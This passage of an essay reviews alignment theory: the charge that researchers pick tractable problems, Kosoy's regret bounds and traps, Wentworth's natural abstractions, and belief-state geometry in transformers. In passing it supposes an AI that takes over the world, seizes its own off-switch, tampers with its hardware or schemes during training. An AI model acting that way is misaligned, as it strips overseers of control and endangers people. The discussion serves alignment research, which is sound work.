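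Another commenter observed that theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. The lists of core problems that Wentworth links to are all different, and Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. The drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp at least knows that he lost them in the park. If theorists can't agree on which problems are hard, then some of those who refuse to choose problems for their tractability must be working on the wrong ones too.

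Wentworth also tells a story about Sam, the head of an AI company, who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, and adopts the ideas that are easier to reconcile with racing. A satirical reply signed AGO retells the story with a researcher called John, who is writing a critique of his field. John writes a provocative dismissal from his armchair rather than careful criticism, which would require him to understand other people's research. AGO suggests that John may need the dismissal to hide his own program's lack of empirical grounding.

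AGO shows how easy it is to explain away someone's work by saying that it suited them. The joke doesn't show that Wentworth's program lacks grounding, and a bad motive wouldn't make his accusation false. But if the story about Sam counts against his strategy, the story about John counts equally against the essay, and neither can replace examining the research. Another commenter made a similar complaint without the satire, saying that people with foundational worries keep repeating that prosaic research ignores the hard part, often apparently without reading the papers. In this commenter's experience, researchers will listen, and even change direction, when someone connects the worry to the details of their work.

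### Turning the charge on mathematics

Wentworth's premises apply to mathematical research only if we add that provability, like a high score on a benchmark, rewards work on the wrong problems. Other mathematicians can check a theorem, a journal can publish it and a funder can count it, but it is harder to check whether its definitions describe anything that a dangerous AI system would do. A theorist who wants a result can also change the assumptions until the proof works, for example by giving the agent unlimited computing time. This is close to the first of Carol's excuses. If the new assumption removes what made the problem hard, the theorem is correct but does nothing for alignment.

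Mathematics does have an advantage over benchmarks here. A theorist has to state her assumptions, so readers can see what she left out, whereas a benchmark score can rise for reasons nobody notices. Readers may therefore catch a theorist's mistake sooner, although her work still gets published.

The charge is a more plausible explanation of the shift from logic to other mathematics than of anyone's decision to do theory at all. Few people do foundational mathematics because it is the easy way to get results. Proofs can take years, and, as Demski found, funding may be hard to get. Someone who wanted quick, visible progress would do better to run experiments on chatbots. But provability might still influence which mathematics a theorist chooses.

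AI systems could strengthen this influence. One commenter worries that automated alignment research will also favor tractable problems, because AI systems will probably be better at prosaic work than at the core problems. Within mathematics, if an AI system can prove a precisely stated conjecture overnight, theorists have one more reason to prefer questions they can state precisely, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

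Most critics of mathematical alignment research complain that it is too remote from real AI, and few accuse it of being too easy. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes Christiano's later research, on what he calls heuristic arguments, as an attempt to solve alignment through "galaxy-brained math proofs". It objects that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably come the same way. If so, Christiano picked the wrong method, though hardly a convenient one. A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly called agent foundations a castle in the clouds, and thought the field's worst intellectual failure was waiting too long to experiment on real models.

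The AI researcher Yann LeCun came closer to the charge in 2017, when he defended machine learning against a colleague who had compared it to alchemy. LeCun argued that engineers almost always build things before theorists understand them, just as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He blamed this on theorists' tendency to study simple things when left to themselves. That amounts to choosing problems for their tractability, though he was not discussing alignment. His examples also suggest that theorists will take on something complicated once engineers have built it.

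Theorists may also choose a problem because it is beautiful. One commenter doubted that Wentworth could stop streetlighting by finding people able to make progress on the hard problems, since easier or more interesting problems would still attract them. A mathematician who spends ten years on an elegant question of no use to alignment has chosen it for some reason other than its importance, though she isn't streetlighting, because the question is difficult.

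### Kosoy's alternative

Kosoy agrees with Wentworth that researchers who want to avoid streetlighting need a community of their own. In her view, research that avoids it consists of mathematical theory together with experiments that test theorists' hypotheses or produce the data theorists most need. Testing a theorem's prediction about how networks learn would qualify, but testing whether a safety filter works on this year's chatbots wouldn't. She calls these conditions more or less necessary, but not sufficient.

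She is right not to call her conditions sufficient, because they concern the method of the research, while streetlighting concerns the choice of problem. A theorist could choose an easy theorem, confirm it with a well-designed experiment, and satisfy both conditions without helping alignment at all. The theorist would learn from the experiment if the theorem's assumptions failed in every real network, but not if the theorem was true of real networks and about something unimportant.

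Kosoy wants the new community to have its own organisations, conferences, academic labs and training, and perhaps its own journals. It would stay in contact with the rest of AI safety but separate enough to preserve its standards. But the argument about Alice and Bob would apply there too. If its conferences and journals reward finished theorems, its members will drift towards problems that produce them. Kosoy says her own program has plenty of room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly concrete problems, even if they contribute little conceptually. These mathematicians would probably produce many of the visible results, so someone else would have to keep checking that their problems were worth solving.

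### Logic as the original program's own streetlight

The charge can also be made against the original program. If MIRI's researchers studied logical agents because logic was the tool they knew, then they too chose problems because they were tractable, and the theorists who later took up other mathematics were moving away from that practice.

Kosoy's criticism of MIRI may support this. She lists "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers" among its faults. The nails are problems and the hammers are mathematical tools, so if MIRI was looking for nails, it chose its questions partly to suit its tools. But Kosoy gives no example, and the phrase doesn't mention logic.

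The 2014 agenda provides some evidence on this charge. Soares and Fallenstein openly counted the chance of immediate progress among their reasons for choosing a problem, but only alongside its importance for alignment. Weighing both is reasonable and avoids the mistake of the drunk who searches under the streetlight only because the light is better there.

They could also defend logic as an easy case to study before probabilistic agents. This defence works only if probabilistic agents face the same difficulties. If an agent had trouble trusting its successor only because of Gödel's theorem, and the trouble vanished once theorists replaced proof with probability, then MIRI would have been using logic to study a problem that logic had created. The early probabilistic versions met many of the same obstacles, which gives the defence some support.

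Later research is better evidence. Kosoy uses learning theory, yet she took up several of MIRI's questions. If those questions had mattered only because researchers could study them with logic, someone with different tools would have had little reason to keep them. This evidence isn't fully independent, because MIRI supported Kosoy's work and she knew its list of problems. Still, it suggests that MIRI did not choose all its questions to suit its tools.

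MIRI's slow progress also fits the charge badly. Streetlighters should have plenty of results or else move to an easier problem, but MIRI had too few results to satisfy its own leaders. The commenter who compared the theorists' lists thought the field had probably suffered as much from perseveration (persisting with an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach) as from streetlighting, citing the many research programs from 2018 that had made little progress since. A MIRI theorist who spent eleven years on the same questions looks more like an Alice who refused to leave than like Bob.

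Kosoy's remark is better read as a criticism of MIRI's tools than of its questions. She still considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential, which would be odd if MIRI had chosen its problems because they were tractable. On this reading, she thinks MIRI should have looked harder for mathematics suited to its problems.

Wentworth recommends much the same thing in his advice on recruitment. *The Field of AI Alignment* asks for people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, and he later explained that he mainly wants their large stock of applied mathematics. He says such people notice when a hard problem resembles one they already understand, and try the tools that worked there. His evidence is his own experience of physicists, including those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. One commenter asked whether physicists make progress on the core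 problems or just spend longer looking at them.

A theorist who knows many tools is less likely to choose problems to suit any one of them. But every borrowed tool comes with assumptions from the subject where it first worked. A physicist who finds that a familiar method fits an alignment problem still has to check that she didn't change the problem to make it fit.

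## The tractability charge tested on learning theory and natural abstractions

One way to test the charge of streetlighting is to take a theorem and ask whether its assumptions remove the difficulty that matters for alignment. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Wentworth's work on natural abstractions both contain theorems precise enough for this test.

### Regret when mistakes don't last

The standard theorems about regret concern choices with no lasting effects. Suppose a farmer can consult 1,000 weather forecasters, each with a fixed method, and must decide every morning which to trust. Every evening she gives each one a loss, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one. After 10,000 days, she wants her total loss to be little more than if she had trusted the best forecaster throughout, although she can't know in advance who that is.

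The Hedge algorithm lets her do this. She gives every forecaster a weight of 1, and each morning she picks one at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. In the evening she multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small number she chose at the start. If $\eta$ is about 0.074, a useless forecast lowers a forecaster's weight by about 7%.

To see why this works, follow the total weight. With $N$ forecasters it starts at $N$. After $T$ days it is at least as large as the weight of the best forecaster, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if $L^*$ is his total loss. But the total also shrinks whenever the farmer does badly. On a day when her expected loss is $\ell$, it falls to at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$ of its previous size. If her expected losses add up to $L$, then

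$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, her regret is therefore at most about 186, or less than 0.02 a day, and this daily limit falls as the number of days grows. The theorem holds for any weather, even weather chosen by an opponent, provided he can't foresee her random choices.

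Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can never come back. In one possible world, the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round forever and the right door gives 0. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it chooses.

If the agent goes left with probability $p$, its expected reward over $T$ rounds is $pT$ in the first world and $(1-p)T$ in the second. An agent that knew the right door would get $T$ in either. Therefore

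$$\text{regret in the first world} = (1-p)T, \qquad \text{regret in the second world} = pT.$$

The two expected regrets add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Over 10,000 rounds, every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the worlds. Tossing a coin achieves exactly this minimum. The average regret stays at half a reward per round however long the agent lives, because the agent learns which door was right only when it can no longer use the knowledge.

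The theorem about Hedge is still true of this agent, but it is almost useless here. It compares the learner with what each strategy would have lost in the situations the learner actually met. Once the agent is behind the bad door, every strategy earns 0, so by this measure its regret is at most 1, all from the first round, even though it has missed 10,000 rewards. The farmer doesn't have this problem because tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on whom she trusted today. Kosoy's agenda needs a stricter kind of regret, which compares the learner with a policy that could have gone through the other door.

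The doors are the important case for alignment. Kosoy calls a state a trap if, once a learner enters it, regret must grow in proportion to time. Steven Byrnes (2021) points out in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that an AI that takes over the world and kills everyone has entered a trap. According to Kosoy, most known regret bounds for reinforcement learning assume either that the learner can start again or that there are no traps. The tractability charge therefore holds against anyone who offers those bounds as evidence that a powerful AI will learn to behave well, because the bounds leave out the mistakes that people fear most.

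### Advice, partial hypotheses and what they cost

Kosoy has worked directly on the missing part with delegative reinforcement learning, her method for avoiding traps. An AI and a human adviser have the same actions available, and at each step the AI either acts or hands over to the adviser. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the adviser could take in the same situation, and it hands over less often as it learns. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. From these assumptions she proves a regret bound that holds even if the world has traps.

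At the two doors, the AI would hand control to the adviser, the adviser would go through the good door, and the regret would be 0. But this works only because the adviser already knew which door was safe. If the adviser picks the wrong one with probability $q$, the expected regret is $qT$. For an adviser who is wrong 1% of the time, that is 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is far less than 5,000 but still grows in proportion to time.

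The assumption that the adviser sometimes takes the best action is also strong. Because the AI avoids anything the adviser wouldn't do, it stays out of traps that only a superhuman intelligence could find, but it also misses good plans that only such an intelligence could find. If the best action is part of one of those plans, the adviser never takes it and the theorem doesn't apply.

Kosoy later relaxed the assumption that the adviser never enters traps. She proposed the Hippocratic principle, that an AI shouldn't make things worse, in the user's own judgement, than if the user had carried on alone. In her example, a user works on a hard task and regularly reports the chances of succeeding or failing over the next hour, day or month. The AI learns what the user tends to do and how the user later feels about the results. It then generates a few things the user might do next and picks the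 most promising.

Byrnes gives an example in which the user has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour. If the AI chooses the best of five actions drawn from her own habits, the chance that it picks a disastrous one is at most 5%, even if it wrongly rates that action as the best. An AI that searched all possible actions for the most promising one would have no such limit. The first AI takes over for the hour only if it can show that the likely gains outweigh the added risk. This method works even if the user sometimes falls into traps, but one commenter pointed out that it requires her to judge her own chances accurately.

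A commenter who is evidently Kosoy replied that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution. An earlier version of delegation assumed that the user's most likely action was the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires only that the user avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action, and the Hippocratic scheme requires even less. Someone who chose problems only for their tractability would have had no reason to relax assumptions that already gave her a theorem.

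Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is meant to remove another assumption, that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Each of its hypotheses is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set also contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis leaves open whatever these distributions disagree on. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and an agent suspects that every odd-numbered digit is zero. The agent can represent this as the set of all distributions that make the odd digits zero, without any opinion about the even digits, which might follow a rule too complicated for any computer.

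Planning for the worst case under such a hypothesis $H$ means choosing the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in H} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{reward of } \pi].$$

Suppose someone offers the agent a choice between 10 cents for certain and a bet that pays a dollar if the next digit is zero. The agent should take the bet when the next digit is in an odd position, because the bet then pays a dollar under every distribution in the set. When the position is even, it should take the 10 cents, because the bet pays nothing under some of the distributions.

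This lets an agent learn part of a world too large for it to model, which is the difficulty Demski and Garrabrant described with Emmy. It doesn't help with the doors, because if both worlds are in the set, the best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, and the regret is still 5,000. Infra-Bayesianism and delegation restore different parts of the original problem, and an agent in the real world would need both.

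### Whether the proof hides the hard part

Byrnes admires Kosoy's work and thinks she should continue, but he suspects that her approach avoids the hardest part of alignment. He studies how to make AI safe if it learns in roughly the way the human brain does, and whenever he considers a realistic design, he finds it very hard to prove that it would let people switch it off.

Kosoy's approach seems to give such a proof with almost no extra work. If the AI's objective is good, an AI that seized its own off-switch would score badly, so a regret bound rules this out without any discussion of off-switches. Byrnes said he couldn't find a particular flaw in this argument, but that it seemed too easy.

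Kosoy compared it with cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure without listing the ways someone might attack it. If the proof's mathematical assumption holds, for example that a certain function is hard to reverse, the proof covers every attack within the model. Such a proof still takes a great deal of work. Kosoy added that she does think about the failures on Byrnes's list, and uses them to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away.

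Her comparison is a good answer to the complaint that the argument is too easy, but it also shows where such proofs can fail. Attackers often break a secure protocol by using something outside the model, such as the time a computer takes to reply. The guarantees in Kosoy's agenda similarly cover only the AI's intended output, not messages it sends some other way by exploiting a fault in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it, but this is extremely slow. An agent that can tamper with the computer it runs on is one of the oldest concerns in agent foundations, and the theorem doesn't cover it, so it needs a separate solution.

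Byrnes also had a more specific objection. To help a person write an essay on alignment, for example, an AI must foresee ideas that the person hasn't had yet. He doubts that it could do this by adjusting the probabilities on a list of hypotheses. It would have to try out lines of thought, notice which are fruitful, and set itself goals such as understanding a certain branch of mathematics. But a system that pursues goals to understand the world might see that being switched off would stop it from understanding. On this view, the danger arises while the AI is still building its picture of the world, so nobody could prove a regret bound for it without first solving the problem that the bound was supposed to solve.

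Kosoy agreed that an advanced AI must learn how to think, and said she was trying to formalize this. She denied that it undermined her approach. She said the danger Byrnes described would appear in her theory as hostile hypotheses among those the AI considers, and that her claims were about the standard any algorithm should meet.

Kosoy and Byrnes could both be right. If Kosoy's standard is a good one, an algorithm that meets it is safe within her model, however it works inside. Byrnes doubts that anyone will find a powerful algorithm and prove that it meets the standard without confronting the dangers he lists, though he rated his confidence in the review as low. Settling the matter would take a regret bound for a learner that invents its own concepts, and neither could cite one in 2021.

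The charge against the learning-theoretic agenda is therefore fairly weak. Kosoy chose to work on traps and worlds too large to model because they are hard problems that standard learning theory had avoided. The charge is stronger against the idea that her existing theorems show how to make a powerful AI safe, because each one requires the human adviser to supply something that nobody knows how to guarantee. But Kosoy reports many open problems in her agenda, so she doesn't seem to regard the theorems as a finished solution.

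### What natural abstractions claims and proves

Wentworth began with a claim about the world and had to find the mathematics for it, whereas Kosoy began with a theory that already had many theorems. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth suggests that when people think about some part of the world, they usually use a summary of the information about it that matters far away, which is much smaller than the thing itself. He conjectures that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, which is why he expects different minds to share them.

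Anyone can work out how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of the metal, by measuring the average speed of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. This information is redundant, since many patches contain it. But the exact motion of a single atom can't be recovered from a patch on the other side of the gear, and it makes no difference to anyone standing nearby. Humans, robots and aliens who need to know about the gear would therefore all have reason to track its speed rather than the motion of a single atom.

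Soares, who had hoped for something similar before he read Wentworth, gives the example of a box of gas. Someone predicting the speed of one particle a long time from now can do little better than use the average energy of the gas. A superintelligence can't do much better either, unless it knows the starting positions well enough to simulate every collision. A slightly cleverer mind has nothing to discover between the human forecast and the perfect simulation. If "tree" and "person" are even roughly like "energy", an advanced AI would probably have those concepts too, and people might be able to find them inside it.

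Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the children's game of whispering a message along a line, makes part of this precise. If each variable in a chain depends only on the one before it, information about the first variable can be lost along the way but never regained, so the amount that survives must approach a limit. In Wentworth's summary, information in the long run is either conserved perfectly or lost completely.

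For example, suppose that the message consists of two digits, each 0 or 1. Every player passes on the first digit perfectly, but gets the second one wrong 10% of the time. After $n$ players, the chance that the second digit is still right is

$$\frac{1 + 0.8^n}{2},$$

which is 66% after five players and less than 51% after twenty. Someone far down the line knows the first digit exactly and almost nothing about the second. The first digit is what the theorem would pick out as the abstraction.

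In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) checked how much of the hypothesis such theorems support, and the results were uneven. They divided the hypothesis into nine claims, confirmed their understanding with Wentworth, and wrote out full proofs where he had given sketches.

| Claim | What Chan and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The telephone theorem | Full proof |
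| If a small summary captures everything a large, sparsely connected system reveals about some parameters, most of the system has a convenient mathematical form | Proof, apart from some technical conditions |
| Wentworth's different definitions of an abstraction all pick out redundant information | Proof sketches only |
| The redundant information is small compared with the whole system | No theorem |
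| Abstractions come in separate units, like "speed" and "temperature", instead of blending into one another | No theorem |
| Different minds learn the same abstractions | No theorem, and mixed experimental evidence |

Wentworth had hoped to connect the second result in the table with redundant information. He told the reviewers that his proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. He had also written that the claim about small summaries was "basically proven" by the telephone theorem. The reviewers disagreed because the theorem doesn't cover the size of the summary, and Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited.

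The claims that would help alignment most are the ones without a theorem. People could hope to point an AI at a human concept if the AI also had that concept in a separate, recognizable form. The telephone theorem doesn't show that an AI would.

### The parts that the theorems leave out

One gap is that information can be present without being usable. Chan and colleagues give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way contains the same information as the original, but nobody can read it. An AI might similarly contain all the information in the human concept of honesty, but in a form no person could extract it from. Wentworth agreed completely, and said the way minds encode abstractions had become his main research problem.

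The definitions also depend on how the theorist divides the world. If two particles are always together, either both at position 1 or both at position −1, each one's position can be inferred from the other's, so the information is redundant. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. That distance is always 0 and gives no information about the centre, so this description has no redundancy, even though the particles are the same.

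Wentworth replied that the universe has a natural division, since things mostly affect what is near them, and that it would be odd to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. The reviewers were not convinced, because physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their common centre and each one's distance from it. The locality of physical effects probably rules out the strangest descriptions, but Wentworth needs it to rule out every reasonable description that would change the answer, and this example suggests that it doesn't.

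For the tractability charge, the most serious gap is that the telephone theorem concerns an infinitely long chain. In the example above, the second digit still carries useful information after five players, but the theorem can't be used to work out how much. Chan and colleagues point out that most useful concepts are like that digit. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. After many hours of questioning Wentworth about a related theorem, Soares complained that he could learn nothing from it about windows because there are only finitely many.

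Here the provable problem does leave out the hard part of the original. Results are often easier to prove in the infinite limit because small errors and special cases disappear there, but ordinary concepts belong to finite cases, where those complications remain. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too. He had kept his proofs informal partly because he knew that a finite version would eventually have to replace them, and he later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

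Experiments might have shown sooner which assumptions mattered. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly a claim about the world, and he developed the theory to test it. Finding the redundant information in even a piece of wood by brute force would take an impossible amount of computing, so he wanted theorems that would shorten the search. But Chan and colleagues noted that almost two years after he announced the project, no one had run a major test. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, without worrying yet about defending them.

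His later theory deals with some of these gaps. Shallow Review's page on natural abstractions lists *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, a 2025 paper by Wentworth and David Lorell. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, and an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses. A simple case shows how two minds with different ontologies might be forced to share a latent variable.

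Suppose two systems observe a left patch and a right patch of the gear, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. One explains the patches with a variable $A$, and given $A$, neither patch gives any further information about the other. The other system uses a variable $B$, the gear's speed, which it can read exactly from either patch alone. Given $A$, the reading of $B$ from the left patch is independent of the reading from the right. But the two readings are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. So $B$ is fixed once $A$ is known, which means $B$ is a function of $A$. The first system's explanation therefore includes the gear's speed, whatever concepts the system started with.

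This argument needs only two patches and no infinite limit, and unlike the telephone theorem, it is about two minds sharing a concept. It still depends on how someone divided the gear, and two real patches would give slightly different readings. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone could compute $B$ from $A$ in practice, so the problem of the scrambled message remains. A reviewer of the work by Chan and colleagues suggested that natural abstractions needs more learning theory for this reason. If all minds are to learn the same concepts, someone has to show which concepts a mind can learn from limited data and computing power.

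### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can also look for shared concepts in real systems without waiting for the theory. Chan and colleagues collected evidence for and against them. Networks that classify images often develop similar internal circuits and learn to recognize examples in a similar order, and AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use. But copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their training runs behaved differently on new tasks. In a 2023 experiment that Chan co-wrote, small networks learning the same kind of algebra found different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

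The algebra experiment is some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, especially as its networks were far more alike than a human and an AI are. But an algebra exercise has several equally good solutions and does not describe anything physical. Wentworth's argument is about concepts that summarize physical things, so evidence about trees or faces bears on it more directly.

One forum reader who is usually critical of agent foundations made an exception for natural abstractions, saying the hypothesis seems to hold, at least roughly, for today's AI. The reader cited an experiment as evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different AI models are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Another participant looked at the experiment and found a table of correlations with no account of the method or the data, which is too little to settle anything.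 Still, the exchange shows that people can argue about natural abstractions by looking at networks, an advantage over much other foundational work.

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, judged the natural abstractions program by its aim. He expects an AI's abilities to improve suddenly at some point and extend to new areas, while whatever had kept it aligned fails to carry over. He reviewed about a dozen plans and found that most assumed this problem away or tried to avoid it. Natural abstractions, he wrote, seemed instead to be "trying to attack the actual problem", because a theory of concepts might still apply after an AI had changed how it thinks.

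Soares also thought Wentworth's guess was wrong, at least the part about using such a theory to understand an alien mind. His verdict is therefore more useful evidence about streetlighting, since he had no wish to promote the theory. He can't be cited in the same way about learning theory, because he warned that he would be especially brief about Kosoy.

The tractability charge fails against Wentworth's choice of problem. It holds against some of his theorems, which covered infinite chains and pure information when the hard problems involved finite systems and usable concepts. For a while, it also held against his own account of what those theorems proved. He has since moved towards the missing parts, as one would expect of someone who had solved an easy case first.

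Even if he succeeded, another difficulty would remain. The participant who dismissed the correlation table found it plausible that the world has natural abstractions, but very unlikely that an advanced AI would rely on them enough for people to redirect it by choosing a new concept as its goal. The same critic added that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of temperature or entropy, so humans had managed without these supposedly natural concepts for 99.8% of their history. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the hypothesis is about what minds can learn when they need to, and students now learn about temperature at school.

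The point about goals is harder to answer. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and biologists eventually understood this, but people didn't make it their aim and invented birth control anyway. Soares says that finding an AI's concepts, with a method that still works when the AI's way of thinking changes, is only the first step towards getting it to pursue one of them.

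## The reply that a theory of agency must apply to deep learning

Many people in alignment want theories of agency to apply to deep learning, because a researcher can solve an important problem and still produce nothing that applies to the AI systems companies are building.

### The argument and its two forms

They argue that the first dangerous AI systems will probably be trained neural networks, and that a theory that doesn't apply to such networks can't help anyone align them. They conclude that foundational researchers should change their mathematics until it applies.

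The weak form of the argument is only that a theory must fit today's language models. One commenter advised agent foundations researchers to test their ideas on real models, because a theory of intelligence has to fit both language models and AGI, even if the two are very different. For example, a theorist may believe that language models don't have goals in the sense that AGI will. She should then be able to explain why they still get things done, and she might learn something about goals by finding out.

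The strong form of the argument is that theorists should build their theories by studying how network training works and what it produces. Under the weak form, they may start from logic if they eventually check their results against a network.

The premises support the weak form much better than the strong form. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency even of engines designed after physicists worked it out, and one of Kosoy's regret bounds would apply to a neural network if the network met the bound's assumptions. The strong form also requires the premise that theorists who start from something other than neural networks will never develop a theory that applies to them.

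In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher in alignment theory, said he looks for three things in scientists who might join the field. They should care about alignment, believe that it needs theory as well as experiments, and have accepted the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built from human knowledge. He complained that some academics still hadn't accepted the success of language models and others took no interest in how deep learning works in practice. These are requirements for researchers, so a theorist could meet all three while working on a theory that doesn't mention neural networks.

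In the same conversation, Nora Ammann wanted agent foundations to exchange ideas closely with applied work such as interpretability, but she also wanted a wide range of approaches, including MIRI's older one. Every theory leaves out some details of the world, and nobody knows in advance which are safe to leave out, so she would rather have several theories that leave out different details.

The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the strong form. It argues that without a theory of training, developers are building AGI by trial and error. It wants researchers to forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that people can intervene before training finishes. It also wants guarantees that cover agents able to run on real hardware, instead of "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff inductors, the uncomputable ideal predictors on which AIXI depends. It suggests some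 of Kosoy's proposals as starting points, so on this question it wants to extend her agenda.

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives a different version in *What just happened?* (2026). He thinks that both MIRI and Paul Christiano saw understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch. Christiano proposed instead to align AI that people had built without that understanding. Ngo points out that even if companies build AI without understanding intelligence, researchers could still use such an understanding to align it. This is why agent foundations excites him. His plan requires the theory to apply to neural networks eventually, but theorists don't have to start with them.

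### Belief states inside a network

Computational mechanics offers one of the clearest tests of whether foundational mathematics can describe a trained network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues, including Gietelink Oldenziel, used it to predict what a network should contain, and then looked inside to check.

They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences from simple hidden processes. One of the processes they describe repeats a cycle of three steps, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer sees only the digits and has to work out where the process is in its cycle.

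Suppose the observer starts with no idea where the process is in its cycle, and then sees a 1. The digit came either from the step that always produces a 1 or from the random step, which does so half the time. The observer should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the random step coming next and 1/3 to the cycle starting again. If the next digit is a 0, the process is then equally likely to be about to start its cycle or to produce its fixed 1.

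In general, let $b_i$ be the observer's probability that the process is in state $i$, and let $P(x, j \mid i)$ be the chance that a process in state $i$ produces the digit $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the observer's new probability for state $j$ is

$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i \, P(x, j \mid i)}{\sum_i \sum_k b_i \, P(x, k \mid i)}.$$

The full list of these probabilities is the observer's belief state, and it contains more than a forecast of the next digit. An observer who has seen "10" thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. So does an observer who has seen "01", because the random digit must be next. But the digit after the next one is certain to be 0 if the observer has seen "01", and has a 25% chance if the observer has seen "10".

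A network that kept only its forecast of the next digit would lose this difference and predict later digits less accurately. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a well-trained network to keep the whole belief state, even though it is trained only to predict the next digit.

Their main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers in the network's last layer after each sequence. They then used linear regression to look for weighted sums of these numbers that matched the correct beliefs, and the resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the same method put every point in the middle of the triangle, so the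 regression alone had not produced the pattern.

In this process, anyone who knows the forecast for the next symbol can work out the belief state, so the researchers couldn't tell from this experiment which of the two the network represented. They then tried a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between forecasts much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the representations from all the layers.

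This is a strong result because the theory's prediction was detailed and could easily have failed. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the two-random-bits task without representing beliefs in this simple linear way, so the design of the network doesn't guarantee the pattern. But the processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers did not test whether the network computes its beliefs with the update above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later proposed an algorithm by which attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, could perform a restricted form of the update.

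### From toy processes to ordinary text

Modelling ordinary language would require far more hidden states than a network can represent. Ten independent variables with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so a belief about the combinations takes 59,048 numbers. But a network can keep a separate belief about each variable, which takes two numbers per variable, or 20 in all. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, reports that *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found this arrangement in transformers trained on artificial data, with each belief in its own nearly separate part of the network.

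Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from toy networks to six public language models. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, most of them new. The models had to work out each process from the letters alone, and their forecasts stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The researchers could read the correct beliefs from the models' internal activity. The best $R^2$ for each combination of process and model was between 0.83 and 0.99.

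They also changed that activity to represent a different belief. The forecasts moved towards what the new belief implied, which didn't happen when they inserted a random belief. A correlation would be weaker evidence that the models use what the researchers found. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well. In three of the four families of processes, they could also recover beliefs surprisingly well when the sequence had no long-range structure to track. The original result was interesting because a belief contains extra information beyond the forecast for the next letter, but they couldn't establish whether that information affects what the model predicts later.

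Jerpelea objected that most of this evidence comes from artificial sequences, and hid a variable inside natural-looking text instead. While a language model wrote, he pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 words or word fragments, then moved to a neighbouring one. He trained a small network on the text and compared its internal activity with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the text was generated. The match was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A network trained on text where the direction jumped at random scored 0.41, so most of the match did not depend on learning the ring. The small difference between the networks disappeared in text before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring would not help, so the difference is some evidence that the first network had learned how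 the direction moves.

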